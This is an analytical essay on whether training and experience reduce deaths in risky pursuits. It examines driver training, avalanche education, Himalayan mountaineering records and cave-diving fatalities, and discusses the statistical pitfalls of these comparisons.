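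Greater exposure explains some of this difference. On his website, Science Serving Society, Leonard Evans notes that the racers reported driving more than the comparison drivers, but further analysis found that the extra distance could not explain the whole difference. The non-moving violations, a category that includes illegal parking, suggest that skill may not explain the rest, since being good at fast cornering gives drivers no reason to park illegally. The racers may have parked more often because they drove more, or they may have cared less about traffic rules before they ever raced, which would be self-selection.

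The study is better evidence against the "Master Driver's License" for drivers with advanced training, which US road-safety officials were seriously considering at the time. Williams and O'Neill thought their results cast considerable doubt on the idea. An Australian review, *Literature on driver training, motor sport, and crashes on public roads*, recommends that future research measure drivers' attitudes and use proper comparison groups. Both are needed to find out why racers crash more.

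### Skid courses

A course that every new driver has to take avoids self-selection. Norway made a course in driving on slippery roads compulsory in 1979. Per Glad evaluated it in 1988 and found that the risk of slippery-road accidents among young men had risen. Finland added compulsory skid training in 1990. Katila and colleagues reported in 2004 that new drivers were more confident than those trained before the reform but had about as many accidents on slippery roads. Both evaluations compared drivers trained before and after a reform, so other changes over the same years could have affected the results.

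A skid course could fail in two ways. Drivers might learn to control a skid and then use the skill to drive faster on ice, which would be risk compensation. Or they might learn very little but overestimate their skill, as the Munich taxi drivers overestimated their anti-lock brakes.

Gregersen (1996), in *Young drivers' overestimation of their own skill*, tested whether such training creates false confidence, using 53 learner drivers. Instructors tried to make one group as skilled as possible at braking and swerving in an emergency. They taught the other group that its ability to do this might be limited and unpredictable. Afterwards the first group rated its own skill higher but performed no better on the test.

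He compared the two courses only with each other, so the gap in confidence could have arisen because skill training inflated learners' confidence or because the other course lowered it. Both groups may also have improved at the manoeuvre. Even so, the more confident learners were no more skilled than the others, which makes the Norwegian result less surprising.

The largest body of experiments concerns licensed drivers. A Cochrane review by Ker and colleagues found 24 randomised trials of further training for this group. In the 15 that reported crashes, trained drivers had 2% fewer than untrained ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the trials tested remedial courses for drivers with bad records, and many of these courses taught traffic law and attitudes rather than car control. The review is therefore good evidence that ordinary post-licence courses do little for safety,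 but it provides little evidence on whether real gains in skill make drivers bolder.

Road-safety specialists now put more weight on what drivers choose to do. TRL, a British transport research organisation, distinguishes driving skill from driving style in its review of training for new drivers. The review also covers graduated licences, which at first keep new drivers out of high-risk situations. *Training Drivers To Have The Insight To Avoid Emergency Situations* (2017), which cites Gregersen's experiment, recommends that courses make drivers aware of risks and of their own limits.

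### McCammon's avalanche victims

Most drivers use the same roads after a course as before it, but backcountry skiers, who ski outside resorts on slopes that nobody has made safe, choose their terrain every time they go out. Avalanche courses teach them to recognise and avoid slopes that are likely to slide, and to limit the harm if they misjudge one.

In *The Role of Training in Recreational Avalanche Accidents in the United States*, McCammon looked for both kinds of caution in accident records from the winters of 1972–73 to 1999–2000. He could establish the victims' training in 344 of 546 recreational incidents. He left out guided trips. In 90% of the 344, the victim or someone in the party had set off the avalanche, so better decisions could have prevented most of these accidents.

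For each accident, McCammon counted how many of seven signs of danger were present:

- a high or extreme danger rating in the regional forecast
- an obvious avalanche path
- a terrain trap, meaning a feature such as a gully that makes a slide more harmful
- other avalanches that the party had seen within the past 48 hours
- cracking, collapsing or hollow sounds in the snow
- obvious wind loading, where the wind has piled up extra snow
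- rain or above-freezing temperatures

He then counted how many of six precautions the party had taken. These were wearing beacons (radio transmitters that help rescuers find a buried person), carrying shovels and probes, having a companion, agreeing on a plan, exposing as few people as possible to the slope at once, and keeping the exposed person in sight or earshot. For each level of training, he combined the medians into a risk score:

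**risk score = median hazard signs ÷ (1 + median precautions)**

The 1 prevents division by zero when a party took no precautions. His medians give these scores:

| Highest training in the party | Share of accidents | Hazard signs | Precautions | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 2.1 | 1.1 | 2.1 ÷ 2.1 = 1.00 |
| General awareness of avalanches | 24% | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 ÷ 2.7 = 0.74 |
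| Basic course of a day or two | 31% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 ÷ 3.2 = 0.81 |
| Several courses and years of experience | 14% | 2.1 | 3.4 | 2.1 ÷ 4.4 = 0.48 |

Victims with advanced training had risk scores less than half as high as those with no training. All of the improvement came from precautions, because they had gone onto slopes with just as many signs of danger. Victims with a basic course had faced more danger than any other group, and the difference from the untrained group is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009).

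In January 1993, three skiers who had just finished a two-day avalanche course left the Vail resort. The ski patrol had warned them about the conditions, and fresh slides were visible nearby, but they were confident of finding safe snow and chose a steep gully that the wind had loaded with snow. They set off an avalanche that caught two of them and killed one.

Taking precautions is a form of caution, but it demands less than avoiding the slope. A beacon has to be bought and carried, and going one at a time means some waiting in the cold, while avoiding the slope may mean giving up the whole day's skiing. Yet by McCammon's score, avoiding danger would have helped the basic-course victims more. One fewer hazard sign would have lowered their score from 0.81 to 0.50, while one more precaution would have lowered it only to 0.62.

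If the basic-course victims had faced the same hazard as the untrained, their extra precautions would have lowered their score to 0.66. Their actual score was 0.81, so by the previous section's formula they lost about 45% of the expected improvement. McCammon concludes that the overall pattern doesn't fit risk homeostasis, but that something like it probably affects people with basic training. He also suggests that these people find simple rules too restrictive but don't have enough experience to rely on intuition as experts do.

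The score is crude. It gives every sign and every precaution equal weight, and a party's first precaution halves its score whatever that precaution is, so having a companion counts as much as having a shovel and probe, or a plan. Rescue gear also doesn't stop a slide or protect people from hitting trees. The drop from 1.00 to 0.48 therefore doesn't show that the risk of death halved.

### The skiers who came home

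A more serious weakness is that McCammon studied only people who had accidents. If a course persuades nine in ten skiers to stay on gentle slopes, those nine will rarely appear in accident records. The records will mostly contain skiers like the tenth, so the course will seem to have had no effect on where people ski.

Training can make accident victims' choices look worse even if it doesn't change where people ski. In an invented example, two groups of skiers, one untrained and one trained, each make 8,000 outings on moderately dangerous slopes and 2,000 on very dangerous ones. The untrained group has 8 accidents on each type of slope. The trained group's precautions prevent three quarters of the accidents on the moderate slopes but none on the very dangerous ones, so it has 2 and 8. Very dangerous slopes therefore account for 80% of the trained group's accidents, compared with 50% of the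 untrained group's. An analyst who saw only the accidents might conclude that training had made people reckless, although both groups chose the same terrain and the trained group had 10 accidents instead of 16.

McCammon warns that his results may not apply to winter recreationists in general. He also lacked information on people's field experience and on how willing they were to take risks before they signed up for a course. He suspects that trained victims were better skiers who sought out steeper slopes. If so, their skiing ability may have led them both to take an avalanche course and to choose dangerous terrain, and the course would not have caused that choice.

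Surveys can include people who never had an accident. McCammon and McNeil summarise several in *Risk Management Trends in U.S. Backcountry Avalanche Accidents* (2024). Landrø and colleagues (2022) found that people with more avalanche education judged risk factors more precisely, and Nichols and colleagues (2018) found that trained people were more likely to carry safety gear. In a study by McNeil and colleagues (2023), people who had taken a course felt they had become better at managing risk. Gregersen's results with learner drivers are a reason not to take that feeling as proof of improvement. None of these findings shows which slopes people went on to ski.

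The best sign that avalanche safety has improved is that deaths have not risen with use. McCammon and McNeil cite a 2017 study by Birkeland and colleagues, who conservatively estimated that winter backcountry use in the United States had grown eightfold since 1995, while avalanche deaths had stayed about the same. If that is right, the death rate per unit of use fell to roughly an eighth of its 1995 level. Courses may be one reason, but forecasts and rescue equipment also improved over the same period, and many of the new users may prefer gentle terrain.

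### Trained skiers on slopes rated most dangerous

McCammon and McNeil later examined 240 fatal accidents among backcountry skiers and snowboarders between 1974 and May 2024, again leaving out guided trips. The accidents killed 285 people. They classed 56% of the parties as "risk managing", meaning they had some formal avalanche education, took deliberate steps to reduce their exposure or showed some competence at rescue. Only 11% seemed unaware of avalanches.

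Over the five decades, a growing share of the risk-managing parties' fatal accidents happened on the slopes that forecasters had rated most dangerous that day. Throughout the period, about 80% of the accidents were on obvious avalanche paths. The share involving terrain traps rose from about half in the 1990s to about 80% in the last decade. Some parties had planned to avoid steep slopes and ended up on them anyway. McCammon and McNeil conclude that knowledgeable skiers used their training to reach dangerous slopes, and that the gap between their perceived and actual skill may be growing.

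This is difficulty selection combined with overestimation, and it may well be true of the people who died. But the rising trend has other possible causes. Forecasts improved, and when a forecast is better, more of the day's avalanches occur on the slopes it rates most dangerous, even if skiers behave as before. Successful precautions on easier slopes would also raise the share of deaths on the most dangerous ones, as in the invented example. And with at most about eight of these accidents in a season, the percentages vary a great deal by chance.

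Trained skiers may be dying on worse slopes, but it doesn't follow that a typical trained skier is in more danger than before, because the number of outings has also risen. If total deaths stayed level while outings grew eightfold, deaths on the worst slopes would have risen per outing only if those slopes' share of all deaths had grown more than eightfold.

The accident records are more informative about mistakes in carrying out a precaution. In the decade before 2020, only 50–60% of the risk-managing parties that had a fatal accident had correctly exposed one person at a time, and the figure has fallen since. Some misjudged which spots were safe, and others had trouble communicating or seem to have wanted to stay close together in frightening terrain. These lapses killed 43 people. Because the study covers only fatal accidents, it can't support the claim in its abstract that all the recommended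 behaviours reduced deaths.

Researchers could test whether an avalanche course changes where people ski by randomly putting half the applicants on a waiting list for a season and recording everyone's routes by GPS. They could then compare the slopes the two groups chose on days with the same forecast. Unlike a study of deaths, this would not require any accidents.

### The Castle Peak avalanche

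Both of McCammon's studies exclude guided trips, on which clients pay a professional to make the decisions. On 17 February 2026, an avalanche near Castle Peak in California's Sierra Nevada killed nine of the 15 people on a guided trip, including three of the four guides. It was the deadliest avalanche in the state's modern history.

Blackbird Mountain Guides' *Statements and Reports* (2026) says that all four of the company's guides had training or certification in backcountry skiing from the American Mountain Guides Association and were certified to teach avalanche courses. Their training was well beyond the level McCammon's table calls "advanced".

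The party skied to a group of mountain huts on Sunday 15 February. The Sierra Avalanche Center had issued an avalanche watch that morning, and raised it to a warning at about 5 a.m. on Tuesday, according to Newsday (2026). Blackbird had also posted a video on Sunday telling skiers to "use extra caution" in the coming storm, ArcaMax reports. On Tuesday, the guides combined two groups into one and set out for the trailhead while snow was falling at four inches an hour. The avalanche caught 13 people. A guide and a client who had dropped behind to deal with a faulty ski binding were not caught, and helped dig out the survivors.

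SnowBrains' *Official Report on the Castle Peak, CA, Avalanche That Killed 9* (2026) quotes the findings that the Sierra Avalanche Center published in April. The party had travelled below avalanche terrain and through a runout zone, where sliding snow comes to rest, when an avalanche was likely or very likely. It had not exposed one person at a time, which is the accepted practice. The party was also large, and earlier research had found that groups of four or more are more likely to get caught. Several people wore avalanche airbags, which help keep the wearer near the surface, but nobody deployed one.

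The center relied heavily on two survivors who had been near the back and had no part in planning the route. Wendy Antibus, its education manager, told the radio station KALW (2026) that the center wanted to learn from the accident, not judge the people involved. Blackbird replied that the findings did not include all the facts, according to WTOP News' *Analysis by avalanche experts questions decisions by guides* (2026).

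In August, the company released a preliminary report it had commissioned from Don Sharaf, an avalanche professional with 35 years' experience. Using the guides' records, GPS tracks and interviews, Sharaf found that the party was crossing a wooded valley floor that sloped at only 10–11 degrees. The GPS track suggested that the guides had tried two or three times to cross a creek and get further from the avalanche path, but open water and steep banks had stopped them. According to KALW's *Report sheds more light on California's deadliest-ever avalanche* (2026), the creek would normally have been frozen over, and the avalanche buried the party 50 feet short of a route planned to avoid avalanche areas. The guides had avoided another route because it crossed private land whose owners pursued trespassers.

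The Inertia (2026) quotes Sharaf, who thought the guides had most likely failed to space people out because they did not recognise they were in an avalanche path. Trees hid the slope above, the ground looked like the terrain they had just crossed, and a phone map can be impossible to use in a blizzard. He also wrote that nobody would ever know whether the party triggered the avalanche.

If Sharaf is right, the close spacing resulted from a mistake about the party's location, and more willingness to wait would not by itself have corrected it. The planned route and the attempts at the creek look cautious. The guides knew that the danger was high when they decided earlier to leave the huts. Sharaf writes that guiding in such conditions is an accepted professional practice with proper risk management, but CBS News' *Cal/OSHA investigation on deadly Tahoe-area avalanche finds multiple safety violations*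 points out that he does not explain why they left when they did instead of waiting for the danger to pass. WTOP News reports that the party left to avoid another approaching storm, in which case the guides may have seen leaving as the safer choice.

On 12 August, California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, issued seven citations with proposed penalties of $151,300. It alleged that the guide company Blackbird had wilfully failed to correct an imminent hazard, and cited it for inadequate hazard assessment, training and protective equipment. The largest proposed penalty, $81,000, was for travel in avalanche terrain when the danger was high, according to the Associated Press' *Backcountry guide company faces $150K in fines after California’s deadliest modern avalanche*. The county sheriff has sent the results of a criminal investigation to the district attorney, who will decide whether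 to bring charges.

Blackbird appealed, saying that it had followed all the rules and that a mountain is not a controlled setting like a building site. The company has since closed, and its appeal was still pending when CBS News published *Blackbird Mountain Guides no longer operating months after deadly Castle Peak avalanche*.

The fatal accident at Castle Peak is evidence that avalanche instructors can lead a party into a runout zone during a warning, but a single accident can't show how often they do so or whether less experienced guides would have stayed in the huts. If guiding under high danger is as normal as Sharaf says, many parties must have done it and come home safely.

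## Death rates of experienced Himalayan climbers

Ed Viesturs, an American mountaineer, spent 18 years climbing the world's fourteen peaks above 8,000 metres without bottled oxygen, which he recounts in *No Shortcuts to the Top* (Viesturs and Roberts, 2006). When a journalist confronted him with the death rate on such peaks, he replied that it did not apply to him, because it included poorly trained people on their first expeditions. He believed he learned something from every climb that made the next one safer. *Effects of experience and commercialisation on survival in Himalayan mountaineering* (Westhoff, Koepsell and Littell, 2012) quotes this exchange and tests whether he was right.

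Viesturs's co-author, the mountaineer David Roberts, disagreed with him. *Is High-Altitude Mountaineering Russian Roulette?* (Cheng, 2013) reports that Roberts took an estimate that 1 climber in 34 dies on any given expedition to an 8,000-metre peak, and calculated that Viesturs had faced a 60% chance of dying over his thirty expeditions.

Roberts and Viesturs disagreed about conditional risk, the chance that a climber who has survived every previous expedition dies on the next one. Roberts thought it stayed the same and Viesturs thought it fell. Neither the 60% figure nor Viesturs's survival can settle the question. Roberts had to assume a constant risk to calculate the figure, and about 41% of climbers would survive thirty expeditions even at his rate.

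Viesturs may also have been unusually cautious from the start. On his first Everest expedition, in 1987, he turned back within 300 feet of the summit because he and his partner thought they could get up but might not get down, according to an interview in Territory (2016). To learn how experience affects climbers in general, we need records of many careers, including those of climbers who died early or gave up.

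### Forty years of expeditions

The Himalayan Database includes climbers who came home safely, unlike the avalanche records in the previous section. It draws on interviews that Elizabeth Hawley, a journalist in Kathmandu, and her assistants held with almost every expedition to Nepal from 1963 onwards, before and after the climb.

Westhoff and colleagues used it to study 39,038 climbs by 23,995 people between 1970 and spring 2010. They counted each person on each expedition as one climb and left out anyone who stayed at base camp or worked as a high-altitude porter. In all, 579 people died.

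| Expedition number | Climbs | Deaths | Death rate | Reached the summit | Used a standard route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 23,420 | 348 | 1.5% | 26.7% | 52.1% |
| Second to fourth | 11,363 | 166 | 1.5% | 35.7% | 58.4% |
| Fifth to ninth | 2,998 | 49 | 1.6% | 43.7% | 65.3% |
| Tenth or later | 1,225 | 16 | 1.3% | 50.2% | 70.6% |

Newcomers died at almost exactly the same rate as everyone else, so Viesturs was wrong to think that they were raising the average. The veterans' slightly lower rate of 1.3% comes from only 16 deaths and could easily be due to chance.

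Westhoff and colleagues then estimated the effect of experience on the 23,295 climbs of 8,000-metre peaks. They adjusted for the peak, the year and season, the climber's age and sex, whether the expedition was commercial, whether it used the standard route and whether the climber reached the summit. Each further expedition left the odds of death unchanged, with an odds ratio of 1.00 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.96 to 1.05. (Odds are the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. When deaths are this rare, they are almost the same as the chance of dying.)

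The interval of 0.96 to 1.05 applies to a single expedition, and the effect compounds. Over ten further expeditions, the interval widens to 0.66 to 1.63. The result therefore rules out rapid learning, but it is still compatible with a climber becoming a third safer over ten expeditions, or 60% less safe.

Westhoff and colleagues also estimated how many climbers would die over a career. Cumulative mortality was 10% after seven expeditions and 20% after fifteen. If the risk per climb is a constant p, the chance of having died after n climbs is

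**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

A constant 1.5% risk of death per climb gives a cumulative risk of 10.0% over seven climbs and 20.3% over fifteen, almost exactly the observed figures. It also fits the overall death rate. Over thirty expeditions, the cumulative risk would be about 36%, well below Roberts's estimate for Viesturs.

The career estimate has two weaknesses. It assumes that people who stopped climbing in Nepal would have faced the same risk as those who continued, although 71% of the climbers went only once and only 249 reached a tenth expedition. Depending on who quit, the survivor effect could have made veterans look safer or hidden a real benefit of experience. The estimate also leaves out deaths outside Nepal. The data cover only eight of the fourteen 8,000-metre peaks, so someone who survived five expeditions to Nepal and then died on K2 is counted as a survivor.

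Experience gained elsewhere is missing too. A person on a "first" expedition may have spent twenty years in the Alps or climbed several high peaks in Pakistan. Grouping them with real beginners narrows the gap between newcomers and veterans, which would hide part of any benefit from experience.

### Whether veterans choose harder climbs

Viesturs could still be right about learning if climbers use what they learn to attempt more dangerous mountains. Westhoff and colleagues suggest this explanation for a result they found counterintuitive.

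Veterans, meaning climbers on their tenth or later expedition, chose somewhat deadlier 8,000-metre peaks than first-timers did. Cho Oyu, generally considered the easiest of these peaks, had a death rate of 0.5% and accounted for 31% of first-timers' climbs at that height but only 13% of veterans'. Annapurna I, with a death rate of 4.0%, accounted for 5% of first-timers' climbs and 9% of veterans'. If everyone on a given peak had faced that peak's average risk, the first-timers' mix of peaks would have produced a death rate of 1.56% and the veterans' mix 1.85%, about a fifth higher.

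Route choice, by contrast, suggests that veterans were more cautious. They used the standard route on 70.6% of their climbs, compared with 52.1% for first-timers, and standard routes had a lower death rate than other routes (1.2% against 1.9%). But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the share of climbs on standard routes rose from 22% in the 1970s to 74% after 2000, and a climber's tenth expedition tends to come late in the period. Veterans may have chosen the same routes as others climbing in the same years, or even harder ones.

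The adjusted result is stronger evidence against the explanation. Westhoff and colleagues adjusted for the peak and for whether the route was standard. If veterans were safer on any given mountain but chose more dangerous ones, the adjusted odds ratio should have been below 1, but it wasn't.

Harder climbing within these categories could still hide a benefit of experience. "Non-standard" covers everything from a minor variation to a new line up an unclimbed face, and Westhoff and colleagues found the routes too varied to adjust for individually. They also did not adjust for who did the most dangerous work. About 43% of the deaths happened while climbers were preparing the route, before any summit attempt. If expeditions gave this work to their strongest members, veterans would have faced more danger than first-timers on the same route. That would also be difficulty selection, but made by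 the team rather than the climber.

The causes of death give a hint that veterans were exposed to different dangers. Dividing the published counts by the number of climbs gives the following rates:

| Deaths per 1,000 climbs | First expedition | Later expeditions |
|---|---|---|
| Avalanche | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| Fall | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Altitude sickness or exposure | 1.8 | 3.1 |

Experienced climbers' lower rate of avalanche deaths probably has little to do with their experience, since avalanche deaths fell for all climbers, from about 12 per 1,000 in the 1970s to 2 after 2000. But deaths from altitude sickness and exposure did not rise over the decades, so a historical trend can't explain why they were more common on climbers' later expeditions. Experienced climbers reached the summit more often, so they presumably spent more time in the cold and the thinnest air. This may partly explain why the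 overall death rate stayed level as climbers gained experience.

### Deaths for each summit

Climbers on their tenth or later expedition had just over 50% fewer deaths per summit than first-timers. First-timers had 348 deaths and 6,248 successful climbs, or 5.6 deaths per 100 summits. The veterans had 16 deaths and 615 successful climbs, or 2.6 per 100.

Some of that improvement came from climbing in a later period rather than from changes in the climbers themselves. Among all climbers, deaths per 100 summits fell from 10.5 in the 1980s to 2.2 after 2000. But veterans reached the summit on half of their climbs, compared with 40% for all climbers after 2000, so the later period can't explain all of their success. Experienced climbers most likely became more skilled and used that skill mainly to reach more summits.

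The climber gains more from each climb, but the expected harm is unchanged, so veterans' caution was proportionate only if they climbed no more often than before.

Westhoff and colleagues found that reaching the summit raised the odds of death by 50%, after allowing for other factors, so they compared veterans and first-timers who had the same summit outcome. This adjustment is debatable because, as they acknowledge, summit success is partly a consequence of experience. Adjusting for it removes any extra danger that veterans face because they reach the top more often. If veterans had instead been safer because they turned back more readily, which is the clearest example of caution in mountaineering, the adjustment would have removed that benefit.

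The 50% increase probably understates the danger of going on, because deaths on the way up count as failed attempts. At least 317 of the 579 deaths happened during route preparation or ascent, and including them makes failure look more dangerous than it is for someone who chooses to go down.

Leaving out the adjustment for summiting would probably not change the main result much. If summiting multiplies the risk by 1.5, the veterans' higher success rate would raise their average risk by about 10% relative to first-timers. Spread over nine or more expeditions, that increase is about 1% per expedition, which is well within the confidence interval.

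### Experience on Everest

Cheng studied climbers' successive expeditions with a method engineers use for the lifetime of machine parts. It plots total running time against failures, and the shape of the plot shows whether parts fail less often the longer they have lasted. He also ran a survival analysis that allowed for the year and the mountain. Huey, Carroll and colleagues (2020), in *Mountaineers on Mount Everest*, cite Cheng's study as showing no relation between experience and death rates. This agrees with Westhoff and colleagues, but the two studies are only partly independent because both drew on records of Nepalese expeditions.

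Huey and colleagues avoided most of the difficulty selection by studying only Everest. They tested whether people making their first attempt on the mountain, in spring and by the usual commercial routes, did better if they had already tried another peak in Nepal. The sample had 1,916 climbers from 1990 to 2005 and 3,408 from 2006 to 2019.

Experienced climbers were more likely to reach the summit. In the earlier period, 41% did so, compared with 28% of those without experience in Nepal. In the later period, the figures were 68% and 62%. The death rate of experienced climbers was no different. Among recent climbers who reached the summit, and so faced the same descent, experience again made no significant difference to survival.

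Even the higher summit rate of experienced climbers may not come from learning. Huey and colleagues point out that people who do badly on a lower peak may decide not to try Everest, whereas those who go straight to Everest have had no chance to find out that they cope poorly with altitude.

The null result for deaths is less informative than the sample size suggests. About 34 of the recent climbers died, and about 30% of the group had experience in Nepal. If experience made no difference, we would expect around 10 of the deaths to be among the experienced climbers, and if it halved the risk, around 6. Chance could easily hide a difference of about four deaths, so a large benefit could have gone undetected.

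The Nepalese parliament had been considering limiting Everest permits to people who had already climbed a Nepalese peak above 6,500 metres. Huey and colleagues doubt that this would save lives, and note that about 70% of the climbers with permits from Nepal in 2015–2019 had not previously summited a peak in the country. Their results give reason to expect little from the rule, but can't show that it would have no effect. Having attempted any peak in Nepal is also a weaker qualification than having summited one above 6,500 metres.

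### Sherpas and their clients

Mountaineers use the term "Sherpas" for the hired workers who prepare the route, carry loads and guide clients on Everest. Many return year after year, so if experience protected climbers, we might expect Sherpas to die at a lower rate. *Updates to Mortality on Mount Everest*, by Dodge, Zheng and colleagues, covers deaths among everyone who went above base camp from 1921 to 2024. From 2007 on, 0.5% of Sherpas and 1.0% of other climbers died. Across all Nepalese peaks that require a permit, Weinbruch and Nordby (2013), in *Fatalities in High Altitude Mountaineering*, estimated high-altitude porters' risk of death at 0.73 times that of expedition members.

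These overall rates combine Sherpas and climbers, who do different jobs. Since 2007, 82% of Sherpa deaths on the standard routes happened before a summit attempt, mostly lower on the mountain, where avalanches and collapsing ice are the main hazard. Sherpas have to carry loads through the dangerous Khumbu Icefall repeatedly. By contrast, 77% of climber deaths happened on or after the day of the summit attempt. Climbers' fatal accidents happened at an average of 7,970 metres, more than a kilometre higher than the average for Sherpas.

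The fairest comparison between climbers and Sherpas is the descent from the summit, which both have to make. During the descent, 0.8% of climbers died, compared with 0.1% of Sherpas. Experience may explain some of this gap, but *Death Zone Weather Extremes Mountaineers Have Experienced in Successful Ascents* (Szymczak, Marosz and colleagues, 2021) lists several other explanations from earlier research. Sherpas spend longer in the higher camps and so acclimatise better, they work in groups that can rescue a member in trouble, employers select those who do well at altitude, and many Sherpas are genetically adapted to it. A client who had climbed as often as a Sherpa would still lack some of these advantages.

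Experience can only protect people from dangers they can do something about. A Sherpa with twenty seasons of experience may cross the icefall faster and know when to go, but if his employer sends him through with another load, he can't refuse without giving up the work.

### Why later climbers were safer

Climbing became much safer over the same decades, though individual experience appeared to make no difference. In Westhoff and colleagues' data, the death rate fell from 3.0% in the 1970s to 0.9% after 2000. After adjustment, the odds of death fell by about 2% a year, or more than half over forty years. They conclude that the climbing community's shared knowledge protects people more than personal experience does.

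Boyce and Bischak had come to a similar view in an earlier economic study, *Learning by Doing, Knowledge Spillovers, and Technological and Organizational Change* (2010). They analysed climbs of all fourteen 8,000-metre peaks from 1895 to 1998. Before 1950, no expedition reached a summit and almost half suffered a death, frostbite or altitude sickness. By the 1990s, over half reached the summit and about one in seven had such an outcome. According to Westhoff and colleagues, Boyce and Bischak found that frostbite and altitude sickness became rarer as the total number of previous expeditions to a mountain grew, but that climbers' own experience did not reduce their risk of dying.

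According to Dodge and colleagues, the death rate above base camp on Everest fell from 1.4% in 1921–2006 to 0.7% in 2007–2024, even though the average climber was almost five years older in the later period. Teams now fix ropes along the standard routes all the way to the summit. Falls killed 34 of the 8,030 climbers in the earlier period and 4 of the 7,278 in the later one.

Deaths from exhaustion, altitude illness and other non-injury causes did not decline in the same way. Together with disappearances, which have become rarer partly because more people are around to see what happens, they killed about 9 climbers per 1,000 in the earlier period and 8 in the later one. But the share of climbers who reach the summit has nearly tripled, so the danger of going that high has fallen too. The death rate on the descent by the standard routes dropped from 3.0% of climbers in 1982–2006 to 0.8%.

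Huey and colleagues found that experience had only about half as strong an effect on the chance of reaching the summit in 2018 as it had 25 years earlier. Fixed ropes may be part of the reason, since they protect beginners as well as veterans. Recent climbers also had less experience in Nepal than their predecessors, yet they summited about twice as often and died less often.

Westhoff and colleagues' data do not establish that shared knowledge matters more than personal experience. The effect of calendar year includes everything that changed over time, such as better weather forecasts, clothing and oxygen equipment, and changes in who goes climbing. The study also detected an effect of calendar year but not of experience, without showing that the first was larger. The confidence interval for one further expedition runs from 0.96 to 1.05, which includes 0.98, the estimate for one further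 year, so the data are compatible with an extra expedition protecting a climber as much as an extra year does.

### Adjusting for difficulty

Hospitals that compare surgeons also have to deal with difficulty selection. Their standard remedy is case-mix adjustment, which works as follows:

1. An analyst uses the records of all patients to estimate how the chance of death depends on facts known before the operation, such as age, other illnesses and how urgent the case is.
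2. For each surgeon, the analyst adds up these chances over the surgeon's own patients. The total is the number who would have died if the surgeon had done as well as the average colleague.
3. The analyst divides the actual number of deaths by this expected number. A ratio below 1 means that the surgeon did better than average with patients of that kind.

A rough version is possible for the Himalaya. The published tables give the death rate on each 8,000-metre peak and in two bands of lower peaks (7,000–7,999 metres and below). Applying these rates to the peaks that each group climbed gives the expected deaths:

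| Expedition number | Expected deaths | Actual deaths | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 333.8 | 348 | 1.04 |
| Second to fourth | 176.1 | 166 | 0.94 |
| Fifth to ninth | 48.3 | 49 | 1.02 |
| Tenth or later | 20.5 | 16 | 0.78 |

The most experienced climbers had 22% fewer deaths than their choice of peaks would predict, as Viesturs would have hoped. But only about 20 deaths were expected, so a shortfall of four or five could easily be due to chance. The calculation also doesn't adjust for the date of each climb. Veterans climbed more often in the later, safer years, so adjusting for date would lower their expected deaths and move the ratio of actual to expected deaths back towards 1.

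Properly adjusting death rates for the difficulty of each climb would require a measure of difficulty fixed before the outcome was known. *The collective vs individual nature of mountaineering*, a study of climbing teams, uses some relevant records from the Himalayan Database: oxygen use, the number of camps, the number of hired staff and the days from base camp to summit. But these partly reflect what happened on the mountain, unlike a surgical patient's age and illnesses, which are known before the operation. For example, a party may climb quickly because of an easy route, good weather or unusual skill.

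The published analyses omit several things that determine the danger: the difficulty of the route beyond whether it was standard, the snow and weather on the day, how long each person spent under unstable ice, and who led the hardest sections. They also lack any direct measure of skill, for which the number of trips to Nepal is a poor substitute. The reasons recorded for failing to reach the summit, such as exhaustion or lack of time, don't clearly separate climbers who chose to turn back from those who had to.

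Even with perfect records, adjusting death rates for every factor, including the mountain's difficulty, would be a mistake, because climbers can be careful by choosing an easier mountain.

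## Deaths among expert cave divers, freedivers and BASE jumpers

Cave diving, freediving (diving on a single breath) and BASE jumping mostly lack a record like the Himalayan Database. Researchers have lists of deaths, but they usually have to guess how many people took part and how often. The lists are good evidence of how experts' deaths differ from those of novices, but not of whether experts are safer.

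### How trained cave divers die

A cave diver in trouble can't swim straight up, because there is rock overhead. American courses teach five rules: get cave training, keep a continuous guideline to the surface, use no more than a third of the breathing gas on the way in, breathe a mixture that is safe at the dive's depth, and carry three lights.

The rule of thirds gives divers a reserve that grows with the length of the dive. A diver who uses a third of the gas going in has a third for coming out and a third to spare. If one diver in a pair loses all their gas at the furthest point, the other has just enough for both to get out, provided nothing delays them.

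Buzzacott, Zeigler and colleagues (2009), in *American Cave Diving Fatalities 1969-2007*, reviewed 368 deaths using the files of the Divers Alert Network, a diving-safety organisation that collects reports on deaths but doesn't investigate them itself. Of the victims, 74 had cave training and 208 did not. The files didn't show whether the other 86 had been trained.

| | Trained victims | Untrained victims |
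|---|---|---|
| Average depth | 155 feet | 74 feet |
| Average distance into the cave | 750 feet | 258 feet |
| More than one cylinder, where known | 37 of 42 | 17 of 160 |
| Only one diver died | 78% | 43% |
| No continuous guideline | 12% | 60% |
| Broke the rule of thirds | 26% | 50% |
| Too few lights | 9% | 62% |
| Wrong gas for the depth | 16% | 3% |

The trained victims had gone deeper and further into the caves than the untrained victims, as difficulty selection would predict, but they had also carried more gas and broken most of the rules less often. The exception was the gas rule, which divers usually break by breathing ordinary air too deep. Few of the untrained victims went deep enough to do so.

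Buzzacott and colleagues found that trained victims were more often the only person to die in their accident. The paper describes these victims as having "died alone", but some had a companion who survived, so the difference may arise partly because trained companions were better at saving themselves.

The counts of broken rules are rough, because two reviewers who read the same files initially agreed on only about half of the violations. Trained victims also tended to die later in the period, when equipment was better. Buzzacott and colleagues found almost the same differences when they split the deaths by date instead of training.

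Most of the divers who drowned had run out of gas, whether trained (66%) or untrained (74%), and the most common reason in both groups was getting lost. Of the 62 untrained divers who got lost and ran out of gas, 27 had no guideline and only two had taken a wrong turn. Of the 14 trained divers who did the same, four had no guideline and four had taken a wrong turn, perhaps because long cave systems now often contain several lines.

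Potts, Buzzacott and Denoble (2016), in *Thirty years of American cave diving fatalities*, looked more closely at trained divers who died in the United States between July 1985 and June 2015. They drew on the same archive, so the two studies share many cases. Of 161 victims, 67 were trained, 89 were untrained and five were of unknown status. (The abstract gives 87 untrained, which doesn't add up.)

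The reviewers found a broken rule in only 27 of the 67 deaths of trained divers. Some violations must have left no evidence, but breaking the rules doesn't explain every death. The reviewers did not think that breaking the rule of thirds had contributed to 56 of the 67 deaths, yet 19 of those 56 divers still ran out of gas, for example after getting tangled in a line or stuck in a narrow passage.

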